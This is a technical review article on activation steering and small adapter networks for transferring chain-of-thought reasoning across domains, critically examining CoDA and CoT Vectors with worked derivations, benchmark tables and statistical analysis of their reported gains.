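# Steering language models with activation adapters to transfer reasoning to unlabelled domains

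## Background: hidden states, steering and domains without labels

An activation adapter is a small neural network that sits at one layer of a large language model and corrects its internal vectors as the model processes text. Training changes only the adapter, not the model's own weights. Altering a model's behaviour through its internal vectors is called activation steering, or simply steering, and most work on it has dealt with traits such as tone, truthfulness or willingness to refuse requests. Some researchers now use it to improve reasoning, and in particular to transfer reasoning from a domain with many worked solutions to one with none.

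The most direct attempt, from April 2026, is CoT-guided Domain Adaptation (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written steps between a question and its answer). *CoDA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on worked solutions from one domain and questions without solutions from another, then measured accuracy on the second. The method is meant for fields where expert examples are scarce, such as niche legal jurisdictions or new areas of biomedicine, but the experiments used school arithmetic, logic puzzles and commonsense questions.

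### One question through a transformer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes the following problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers with the same design. Much of the steering evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers each.

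A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at the question mark can take in something from "23" and "20" earlier in the text. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is what attention contributes in layer $l$, $m_l$ is what the feed-forward network contributes, and $h_l$ is the token's hidden state, or activation, after that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper studies toy models of at most two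 layers, but large models have the same additive structure because it is part of the architecture. After the top layer, a final matrix turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs through the layers again.

Steering depends on that addition. If someone adds a vector to the stream after layer 14, layers 15 to 28 process the sum as they would have processed the original. Attention in those layers also carries the change forward to later tokens. The first 14 layers are unaffected until the model generates a different token, which then becomes part of their input.

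### Why written steps help

In the apple problem, a model wrongly answered 27 when its examples contained only questions and answers. When the examples also spelled out their reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Wei and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, before answering, the model printed one dot for each character in the equation it needed. In the other, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as answering directly, so the benefit comes from writing out the reasoning before the answer, not from the extra tokens alone or from a reminder of relevant knowledge.

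The usual explanation is architectural. A forward pass runs through the layers once, from bottom to top, so a result that appears in layer 25 can get back to layer 3 only through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform without writing anything down. For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length, the bound is 11,662 operations, but this counts operations as small as adding two numbers, and a trained model may not use all the depth that its architecture permits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth and precision can, with $T$ written steps, solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve. Without those steps,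 the same transformer can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

How much step-by-step work helps depends heavily on the task. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) ran the same questions twice, once with a tight cap on the output (32 or 64 tokens on most tests) and once with room for step-by-step work. With the extra room, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 23.1% to 91.1% on school word problems and from 16.8% to 84.3% on harder mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 90.5% both ways, which suggests that the short cap leaves enough room to state an answer. On a coding test, writing out the steps lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 45.7%, though the cap there was 256 tokens because the answer had to include a whole function.

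Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own experiments suggest that the gain comes mainly from written steps helping a model carry out a calculation, rather than plan one.

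A correction at one layer adds only a handful of operations to a forward pass, so it can hardly replace a long written calculation. If steering does improve multi-step reasoning by much, it probably does so by changing what the model goes on to write. CoDA allows for this, since the steered model still generates its reasoning as text. It is also far from clear what an adapter could learn from worked solutions to commonsense questions that would help with logic, since writing out the reasoning barely helps with commonsense questions.

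### Prompt, weights or activations

Changing a trained model's input, weights or hidden states can change its behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on cost, data needs, precision and reversibility. Its ratings are best treated as rough, because they synthesise other people's results and the researchers argue that steering should be one of the standard methods.

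Prompting is the easiest method to set up. It needs no training and few or no examples, and removing the prompt removes its effect. But results vary with the phrasing and the order of the examples, and long prompts take up context on every call. The more basic problem in a domain without solutions is that nobody has good examples to put in the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. In its full form it trains all of them, which takes a lot of hardware and data and can wipe out abilities the model had before. There is no way to switch the change off short of going back to the original model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common economy version. Where a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

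$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $B$ is $k \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, with $r$ much smaller than either dimension. In the usual set-up, described in *BaLoRA* (2026), $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, an engineer can merge the product $BA$ into $W$, so the model runs at its original speed, or keep the two matrices separate so that they can be removed later. The original *LoRA* paper (2021) reports that, on GPT-3, the method uses 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory.

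Steering adds to a model's hidden states without changing its weights, so leaving out the addition undoes it. The simplest kind takes very little compute, because computing a steering vector requires only forward passes over some contrasting texts. Ostermann and colleagues put the number of text pairs needed for a stable vector at roughly 80 to 100, though two pairs can be enough to get an effect. An adapter takes more compute because it has to be trained. Steering often does worse than a well-chosen prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM*.

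### Fixed vectors and adapters

A steering vector is a single vector $v$, the same for every input. An adapter is a function $A_\theta$ with trained parameters $\theta$, and its output depends on the hidden state that goes in:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + \alpha A_\theta(h)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and the layer where the addition happens is the injection layer. A fixed vector pushes every hidden state in the same direction by the same amount, which only crudely imitates the effect of a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte analysed prompts as interventions on hidden states and found that they strongly affect some tokens and have little effect on others. One remedy is to keep the direction fixed and vary the strength. Heyman and Vandeputte's models estimate a strength for each token from the activations, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of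 Language Models* (2026) describes a related method in which the strength depends on the context. An adapter lets the direction vary as well.

One drawback of this freedom is that a nonlinear adapter has to run alongside the model, whereas a fixed vector is a constant that an engineer could build into the layer as a bias term. The adapter also has far more parameters, so it can more easily fit peculiarities of the source domain that have nothing to do with reasoning.

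Adapters are older than steering vectors, at least in language models. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, added small modules to every layer of BERT, an early text model. Each module compresses the hidden vector to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinearity, expands it again and adds the result to the module's input. At the start of training, the modules barely change their input, so the model behaves almost as it did without them. BERT with adapters scored 80.0 on the GLUE language benchmark with 3.6% extra parameters per task, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning.

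A year later Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, used such modules to steer a frozen dialogue model towards a style or topic. They already had a method that adjusted the activations by repeated gradient steps for every token, but it was too slow for conversation, so they used it to generate sample dialogues and trained adapters on those.

Steering vectors came from separate research on what goes on inside models. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2023) took the difference in activations between two opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. Other methods train the intervention. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT, 2024), for example, learns low-rank changes to hidden states by gradient descent. CoT Vectors (2025)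 stand in for the effect of reading a worked solution, and CoDA replaced the single vector with an adapter.

### The transfer problem

CoDA starts from two collections of data:

$$D_S = \{(x_i, c_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n_S} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_T = \{x_j\}_{j=1}^{n_T}$$

Each example in the source domain $D_S$ has a question $x$, a worked solution $c$ and an answer $y$. The target domain $D_T$ has only questions. The two sets of questions follow different distributions, $P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$, and the aim is to do well on new questions from the target domain.

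Transfer requires some link between the domains, and Yan and colleagues assume that the function from questions to answers is "shared or related". In a textbook case, such as moving a spam filter from one company's mail to another's, the wording changes but what counts as spam does not. The function cannot literally be the same for school arithmetic and formal logic, because one domain wants a number and the other a verdict on a conclusion. The assumption here is the looser one that both call for a common way of solving problems, such as keeping track of the given facts and chaining them together. Nobody can check this in advance without target answers. If it is wrong, the adapted model may do worse on the target than the original model, which is called negative transfer.

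Six datasets recur in this work.

| Dataset | What a question asks for | Training / test questions in CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | The number that answers a grade-school word problem of two to eight steps | 7,037 / 1,319 |
| MATH | The answer to a competition mathematics problem | Not used |
| LogicalDeduction | The conclusion that follows from a set of premises | 1,200 / 300 |
| FOLIO | Whether a conclusion in plain English is true, false or uncertain under first-order logic | 1,004 / 204 |
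| ProofWriter | What follows, over several steps, from a small theory in plain English | 3,000 / 600 |
| CommonsenseQA | A choice among several options, from everyday knowledge | 9,741 / 1,221 |

CoDA uses GSM8K and CommonsenseQA only as sources in its eight source-target pairings. Every target is one of the three logic datasets, so the results don't measure transfer into mathematics, where written steps matter most.

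Yan and colleagues use "unseen" for target domains whose questions are used in training but whose answers and solutions are not. In CoDA, every training step draws a batch of target questions alongside the source examples. This is a less strict setting than the one usually called domain generalisation, where no target data goes into training. An adapter that does well on FOLIO after training on FOLIO's questions may therefore do nothing for a third dataset, and each new target needs its own pool of questions and its own training run.

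"Without labels" describes only the target domain. The source domain needs a full set of worked solutions, which are expensive to write. Target labels can also enter through the choice of injection layer and steering strength, since the obvious way to choose them is to try several values and keep the one that scores best. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* uses a grid search on scored prompts to pick the strength for its fixed-vector baseline. In CoDA, the strength comes from a sensitivity analysis, and Gemma-3-27B is steered at layer 34, where accuracy on target tasks peaked. Measuring that accuracy takes target answers, and Yan and colleagues mention no separate validation questions. Choosing two or three settings this way leaks little information, but FOLIO has only 204 test questions, so two of them make up about a percentage point, and picking the best of several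 layers on a set that small could yield a gain of a point or so by luck. Choosing the settings on source questions, or deciding beforehand to use the middle layer, would avoid the need for target labels.

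## What a worked solution changes in a hidden state

CoDA's adapter learns from two runs of the same frozen model. In one, the model reads a source question. In the other, it reads the question followed by the worked solution, and its hidden state is then the teacher state:

$$h^* = f(x \oplus c)$$

Here $f$ is the stack of layers up to the injection layer, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. Training pushes the adapter to bring the question-only state close to $h^*$. How useful that is depends on what the gap between the two states consists of. On this point, Yan and colleagues refer to an earlier method from *CoT Vectors* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which bridges the gap with one fixed vector. The same five people published it at ICLR as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), but the results below come from the 2025 version.

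### Attention with and without a solution

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token's hidden state. To update an answer token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far and exponentiates it to get a positive weight. The head's output is the weighted average of those tokens' values.

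Now sort the tokens into two groups. Let $Z_{QA}$ be the total weight, or attention mass, on the question and the answer so far, and let $o_{QA}$ be the average value over those tokens alone. Let $Z_C$ and $o_C$ be the same quantities for the solution. Then

$$o = \frac{Z_{QA}\,o_{QA} + Z_C\,o_C}{Z_{QA}+Z_C} = o_{QA} + \mu\,(o_C - o_{QA}), \qquad \mu = \frac{Z_C}{Z_{QA}+Z_C}$$

The term $o_{QA}$ is what the head would output if only the solution were deleted, and $\mu$ is the share of attention mass on the solution. Wu and colleagues call the bracketed term the CoT shift.

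Suppose a head puts mass 2 on the question and answer, where the average value is 1, and mass 6 on the solution, where the average value is 5. Without the solution, the head outputs 1. With the solution, $\mu$ is 6/8 = 0.75 and the bracket is 5 − 1 = 4, so the output rises by 0.75 × 4 = 3, to 4. Averaging directly also gives (2 × 1 + 6 × 5) / 8 = 4.

This algebra holds for any split of the tokens into two groups, whether or not they involve reasoning. He, Ma and colleagues (2021) had already used it in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* to analyse prefix tuning, a method that puts trained vectors in front of the keys and values in each layer. They noticed that the prefix's contribution has nearly the same form as the adapters that Houlsby and colleagues put into BERT. So even in the simplest case, a steering method has to imitate a function of the current token's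 state.

### What the identity leaves open

Adding a fixed vector replaces that function with a constant. Suppose that on a different question the same head puts mass 2 on each group and the average values are 1 and −1. Then $\mu$ is 0.5 and the bracket is −2, so the solution moves the output by −1. The best single number to add for both questions is 1, the average of 3 and −1, but it is wrong for both.

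Some evidence on how much this matters comes from models that answer questions about images, with example questions and answers in the prompt instead of a worked solution. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, trained a vector for each attention head and let $\mu$ depend on the query. Fixing $\mu$ lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 58.0% on one visual question-answering benchmark and from 52.1% to 50.9% on another. They also measured how far the hidden states at the first answer token were from those of the same model with 32 examples in its prompt. On the first benchmark, the average distance was 43.0 with no intervention, 33.8 with a fixed learned vector in each layer (about a fifth lower), and 30.2 with their method (about 30% lower). Part of the remaining distance may reflect the particular 32 examples, which a general correction shouldn't reproduce.

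The identity also holds only for one head in one layer, within a single run. As Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, the queries, keys and positional scores of the original tokens must stay fixed. These differ between two separate runs. An answer token that comes after a solution leaves the first layer with a different state, so its query, key and value differ in every layer above. The solution also moves the answer further from the question, which changes the attention scores in models that encode relative position.

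Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, give an exact formula for two separate runs, again for examples placed before a question about an image:

$$O_{\text{with}} - O_{\text{without}} = \Delta A\,V_0 + A_0\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,\Delta V + A_D V_D$$

$A_0$ and $V_0$ are the attention weights and values among the question's own tokens in the run without examples. $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in them, and $A_D V_D$ is what the head takes directly from the examples. The first three terms all involve changes in how the model processes the question, so a method that reproduced only $A_D V_D$ would miss part of the examples' effect.

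### Two ways to obtain a CoT Vector

Wu and colleagues obtain their simpler vector by subtraction. They run the model on question, solution and answer, run it again on question and answer only, and take the difference in hidden states at the answer tokens. They then average over the answer tokens $A_i$ of each example and over all $N$ examples:

$$v_E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a \in A_i}\left(h_{\text{CoT}}(a) - h_{\text{no CoT}}(a)\right)$$

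Averaging removes whatever is specific to one question. In the cafeteria problem, the most useful information in the solution is that 3 apples are left after lunch, which hardly any other problem shares. The average may retain a general strategy, or little more than a trace of the fact that a derivation came before the answer. Even part of a real solution can do much more. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, 2026) reports that as little as 20% of a stronger model's solution can be enough for a weaker model to solve problems it previously couldn't. That help presumably depends on information about the particular problem, which a fixed vector can't contain.

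The answer tokens are the same in both runs, so the subtraction compares states at the same tokens. This comparison is harder in CoDA, because its input ends with the question in one run and with the solution in the other. In these models a token can attend only to earlier text, so appending a solution leaves the states of the question's tokens unchanged. The teacher state must therefore come at least partly from the solution's tokens, but Yan and colleagues don't specify which ones in their formulas. If it comes from the last token, some of the gap the adapter learns to close is the difference between a question mark and a full stop.

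Wu and colleagues' other vector is learned. They add a trainable vector to the hidden states at one layer while the frozen model reads question and answer (the student run), and adjust it until the model behaves more as it does when it also reads the solution (the teacher run). The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

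The alignment loss measures the difference between student and teacher hidden states at the answer tokens. The cross-entropy loss is high when the student gives the correct answer tokens a low probability. The teacher's prompt contains a worked solution and an instruction to reason step by step. The student's prompt has neither, so the vector has to make up for both.

At test time the model gets that instruction and writes out its reasoning, with the vector added at every step. The identity, however, applies to an answer token that follows a finished solution. By the time the model reaches the answer, its own solution is in the context and shifts the attention output even without the vector. The identity explains why the two runs differ, but it gives no reason to expect that adding the average difference while the model is still writing will produce a better solution.

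Two of Wu and colleagues' side experiments suggest that the derivation motivates their method more than it explains why it works. If the identity were the reason, the best place to add the vector would be the output of each attention head. When they added it there in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, extracted vectors averaged 58.2% over four benchmarks and learned ones 57.9%, compared with 58.8% and 60.4% when they added the vector to the whole hidden state. In the other experiment, they used the average state after a solution as the vector and did not subtract the run without a solution. The subtraction is supposed to isolate the effect of the reasoning, but skipping it made almost no difference. The scores were 58.5% on Qwen and 56.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 58.8% and 55.8% with the subtraction. They report no comparison with a random vector of the same length, which would have been useful.

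### Gains on four benchmarks

The main experiments used those two models, one specialised in mathematics and one general. Wu and colleagues drew 3,000 worked examples for each of GSM8K, the easier half of MATH and the harder half of MATH. They had only 70 for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. They tested on 1,000 questions per benchmark. The baseline already uses step-by-step reasoning, so any gain is in addition to what written reasoning provides.

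| Model and benchmark (% correct) | Baseline | Extracted vector | Learned vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on GSM8K | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen on MATH-Easy | 69.9 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen on MATH-Hard | 47.9 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen on MMLU-Pro | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, average | 56.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Llama on GSM8K | 77.4 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
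| Llama on MATH-Easy | 62.0 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama on MATH-Hard | 34.6 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama on MMLU-Pro | 44.6 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama, average | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

Much of the learned vector's 4-point average gain on Qwen comes from GSM8K, where it adds 8.9 points. On the other three benchmarks it adds between 1.9 and 3.0. Averaged over those three, the learned vector beats the extracted one by only 0.3 points. On Llama, no method gains as much as 2 points on any benchmark.

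The GSM8K gain is far too large to be luck, but it may not be a gain in reasoning. The starting score of 74.6% is low for a model specialised in mathematics, since Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family, scored 91.1% on school word problems in Kurtulush's tests. In the one success that Wu and colleagues describe in detail, the unmodified model counts the same bids over and over, and either vector stops the loop. Outputs were capped at 512 tokens, so a model that rambles loses points it could otherwise have earned. A vector that keeps the output orderly would therefore raise the score without improving the model's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that the model solves unaided but gets wrong with either vector, because the steered versions imitate the style of the reference solutions but introduce arithmetic mistakes or made-up facts.

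Extracted vectors worked about as well on GSM8K when the model wrote the solutions itself as when they came from the dataset. This is further evidence that the vector is probably eliciting something the model can already do, rather than teaching it something new. If so, anyone who has source questions but can't afford experts to write solutions could use the model's own.

The learned vector has far fewer trained parameters than LoRA, about 3,600 against 10 million for Qwen. The comparison is uneven, though, because Wu and colleagues tuned the learned vector's settings separately for each model and dataset, partly by grid search, but used one general configuration for LoRA throughout. With 100 GSM8K examples, the learned vector reached 78.2% and LoRA 76.0%; with 3,000, they reached 83.5% and 79.0%.

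The loss ablation matters most for CoDA, whose training objective contains no answer loss. On GSM8K, the full objective scored 83.5%, alignment alone 82.9% and cross-entropy alone 78.4%. Alignment alone was only 0.6 points below the full objective, though Wu and colleagues describe both reduced versions as clearly worse. On this evidence, imitating the teacher's hidden states provides nearly all of the benefit, even without an answer loss. The ablation covers only one model and one dataset, with source and test questions from the same distribution.

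### The choice of layer

The CoT Vector scores in the table all come from the best layer, which Wu and colleagues found by testing every layer on the evaluation questions. Choosing the layer this way matters a great deal for extracted vectors, because their average score over all layers is below the baseline.

Suppose a vector has no real effect but changes the outcome on 10% of the questions, half for better and half for worse. On 1,000 questions, the measured difference from the baseline then has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Qwen has 28 layers, and the best of 28 independent draws lies about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would show a gain of roughly 2 points by luck alone. Results from different layers are surely correlated, which lowers the figure. Still, the extracted vectors' gains outside GSM8K are only 1.8 to 2.1 points on Qwen, and all four gains on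 Llama are between 0.9 and 1.2. Selecting the best layer could account for much of that. Choosing the layer on separate validation questions would have shown whether it did.

Extracted vectors improve accuracy in shallow and deep layers, but in the middle layers they help little or not at all and often reduce it, so accuracy plotted against layer forms a jagged U. Wu and colleagues explain this by dividing the layers into three stages: shallow layers encode the text (perception), middle layers solve the problem (reasoning), and deep layers turn the result into words (expression). They argue that each problem needs its own reasoning, so the middle layers have no common direction for an average to capture. In support, they ran a principal component analysis of hidden states from 500 questions and found that it took many more components to account for the variance in the middle layers.

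Wu and colleagues also moved vectors between layers. On GSM8K, the vector from layer 14 scored 66.3% in its own layer and 63.8% in layer 6, both well below the 74.6% baseline, so the harm seems to come from the vector rather than the layer where it is added. The vector from layer 6 scored 78.2% in its own layer and 75.3% in layer 14. Wu and colleagues count the latter as an improvement of 9 points over layer 14's own vector, but it is only 0.7 points better than using no vector. Vector length is a possible confound. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a vector from layer 14 may be relatively large in layer 6, and one from layer 6 relatively small in layer 14. Rescaling the vectors to the same length relative to the hidden states would separate the effect of length from that of the vector's source layer.

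The three-stage account does not easily explain the jaggedness. Layer 14's vector lowers GSM8K accuracy to 66.3%, while layer 15's raises it to 77.6%, and two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network seem unlikely to belong to different stages. The best layer also changes between datasets with basically no regularity, as Wu and colleagues say. Research on simpler tasks usually finds the middle layers best for steering. *From Compression to Expression* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of learning from examples in the prompt, suggests one reason. The model it examines extracts task information from each example up to about layer 14, and from layer 17 on it uses the accumulated information to produce output. CoDA's adapter also worked best in middle-to-late layers, the opposite of a U-shaped pattern. The dip is probably a property of averaged differences in these two models, not a general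 fact about where reasoning happens.

Learned vectors have no such dip. They do best in the first few layers and then stay at or slightly above the baseline. Injecting early may help because all the later layers can process the vector. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang (2026) found that when a model learns from examples, it rotates vectors injected early towards directions relevant to the task and mostly just rescales those injected late. For Qwen, though, the early peak reflects the training settings as well as the position. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for the first four layers and 0.0001 for the rest, because stronger vectors in deeper layers made accuracy collapse.

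### Carrying a vector to another dataset

The most important claim about CoT Vectors for CoDA is that they transfer between datasets. When Wu and colleagues applied a vector extracted from GSM8K to MATH, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 48.6%. A vector extracted from MMLU-Pro raised it to 48.5%, and one extracted from MATH itself raised it to 49.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the vector captures a general strategy for mathematics, and that the MMLU-Pro result may point to a reasoning skill that works across domains.

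With 1,000 test questions, those gains amount to seven questions and six. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.479 \times 0.521}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the baseline runs from about 44.8% to 51.0% and easily contains all the other scores. That is a little too harsh, because both runs answer the same questions and much of the sampling error cancels. What counts is how many questions change from wrong to right or back. If the vector changes the outcome on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, and the interval for the GSM8K vector runs from −1.3 to +2.7. A net gain of seven would be statistically convincing only if the vector had changed the outcome on about ten questions or fewer, which is implausible for an intervention that acts on every token.

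The experiment therefore doesn't show whether transfer occurred. The data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain larger than the 1.8 points from MATH's own vector. Wu and colleagues would have needed about 16,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.7 points, under the same assumption about changed outcomes. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about transfer to distant domains, because GSM8K is also mathematics and MMLU-Pro includes mathematics among its subjects.

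Yan and colleagues also tested transfer into logic, comparing learned CoT Vectors with CoDA. Averaged over the eight source-target pairings, the vectors beat the zero-shot model on all eight language models, by between 2.4 and 7.1 points. That would be much stronger evidence of transfer, but there are problems with the numbers. For Gemma-3-27B, they give the vectors an average of 81.9% in the results table but report 27.7% in the text, where they call it a severe drop. And on the two smallest Qwen models, the learned vectors beat an untrained difference vector by exactly 1.1 points in all sixteen comparisons. Separate measurements on three different test sets are unlikely to produce such a constant margin, so these results need an independent rerun before they can support the claim that a fixed vector carries reasoning from one domain to another.

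## The adapter: form, layer and strength

CoDA replaces the fixed vector with a small network that computes a separate correction for each hidden state. Yan and colleagues cut the frozen model in two at a chosen layer, which for Gemma-3-27B is layer 34 of 62. The lower part reads the question and produces a hidden state $h$. The adapter computes a correction from $h$ and adds it:

$$z = h + A_\theta(h)$$

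Layers 35 to 62 then continue from $z$, and the model writes out its reasoning and answer.

For each source question, training reduces the squared distance between the corrected state and the teacher state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reason}} = \lVert h + A_\theta(h) - h^* \rVert_2^2$$

A second loss, with equal weight, pulls the corrected states of source and target questions together. Neither loss involves anything above layer 34, so no gradient has to pass through the language model and training takes little compute. However, training does not measure whether the model reasons better when its upper 28 layers receive $z$ instead of $h$.

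Yan and colleagues train the adapter for at most 50 passes over the data and report that its initial value is zero. If every parameter started at zero, the adapter could learn only a fixed vector. With any common activation function, the hidden units would output zero and both weight matrices would get zero gradient, so only the output bias would change. Presumably only the output matrix starts at zero, so that the model behaves normally at first and the adapter can still learn.

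### What squared error can teach

Let $m(h)$ be the average teacher state over all questions that leave the model in state $h$. For any output $a$ that the adapter might aim for,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - h^*\rVert^2 \mid h\big] = \lVert a - m(h)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^* - m(h)\rVert^2 \mid h\big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on $a$, so the loss is lowest when $a = m(h)$. The ideal correction is therefore $m(h) - h$.

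Suppose one coordinate of the teacher state is +1 when the solution concludes "true" and −1 when it concludes "false". If $h$ contains no information about the verdict, the best value for that coordinate is 0. If $h$ makes "true" 80% likely, the best value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The adapter can strengthen evidence for a verdict that is already in the question state, but it can't supply a verdict that depends on steps the model hasn't yet carried out.

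This argument depends on the adapter's limited capacity. Two different questions almost never leave a model in exactly the same state, so a powerful enough function could solve the problem from $h$ and output the right teacher state. CoDA's adapter is far too small to do that on a multi-step problem, so in practice the average is over questions it can't tell apart.

How well a question state predicts the answer varies by task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on tasks such as finding the parity of a string of digits, early states predict the final answer at close to chance, and the precise answer becomes readable only one step before the reasoning ends. On some other tasks, early states carry a coarse signal. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to read yes-or-no answers from the hidden state at the last prompt token, and treats those it can read as commitments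 made before the reasoning. Logic puzzles with several dependent steps are probably closer to the parity case.

As with extracted CoT Vectors, averaging leaves only what the teacher states have in common, including the fact that a solution has just ended. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe of a hidden state may detect what the model is about to write, not what it will conclude. If CoDA takes its teacher state from the end of a solution, that state probably encodes that the model is about to give the answer. Adding this to a question state might lead the model to answer before it has reasoned. Comparing the length of the model's output with and without the adapter would show whether this happens.

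### Vectors, linear maps and networks

*ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention by the function that changes the hidden state $h$, the token positions where it acts, and the layer. The function determines how much the correction can depend on $h$. The table compares four options for this function in a model whose hidden states have 5,376 numbers, as in Gemma-3-27B.

| Form | Correction | What can differ between hidden states | Trained parameters |
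|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | $v$ | Nothing | 5,376 |
| Gated vector | $(w \cdot h + b)\,v$ | The amount and sign, along one direction | 10,753 |
| LoReFT, rank 8 | $R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$ | The amounts along 8 directions, as linear functions of $h$ | 86,024 |
| Two-layer network, 1,344 hidden units | $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ | The amounts along up to 1,344 directions, as nonlinear functions of $h$ | About 14.5 million |

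LoReFT is the main method in *ReFT*. The eight rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $Rh$ gives the coordinates of the state $h$ along them. LoReFT replaces those coordinates with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The gated vector is a rank-one version of DiReFT, the simpler variant in the same paper.

The last row is a reconstruction of CoDA's adapter. Yan and colleagues call it lightweight and nonlinear but do not give its dimensions. They report 7.4 million trained parameters for Gemma-3-12B, whose hidden states have width 3,840, and 14.5 million for the 27B model. A network that reduces a state of width $d$ to $d/4$ and expands it back to $d$ has two matrices of $d^2/4$ weights each, or $d^2/2$ in total. This gives 7.37 million weights for the smaller model and 14.45 million for the larger, consistent with both reported figures. Other designs would also fit,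 such as three matrices of $d^2/6$ weights each, but the two-layer bottleneck is the simplest and resembles the adapters that Houlsby and colleagues added to BERT.

The adapter is about a quarter the size of the LoRA baselines that Yan and colleagues report for these two models, but nearly 2,700 times the size of a fixed vector. It may also be large enough to memorise some of the source domains. FOLIO has 1,004 training questions and LogicalDeduction has 1,200, both fewer than the 1,344 hidden units. If training uses one state per question, the hidden units' activity patterns for the FOLIO questions will usually be linearly independent, so some output matrix can map them exactly onto any 1,004 teacher states. The source loss could then fall to zero without the adapter learning anything general. The second loss and early stopping may prevent this, but confirming it would require measuring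 the error on held-out source questions.

Whether the adapter needs to be nonlinear is an open question. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) steered the output of whole transformer blocks, where CoDA also adds its correction. They came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters, and found linear corrections sufficient to recover the fine-tuned behaviour. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from complexity. Their network moves the hidden state in several small steps and recomputes the direction each time. On AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their answers, it scored 0.837 out of 2 with one step and 1.015 with three. However, mentioning a concept is a different task from reasoning, and the network has 97.6 million parameters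 for a model of 2 billion. Comparing CoDA with a linear adapter trained on the same two losses would help answer the question, but Yan and colleagues' ablations remove the losses and leave the adapter's form unchanged.

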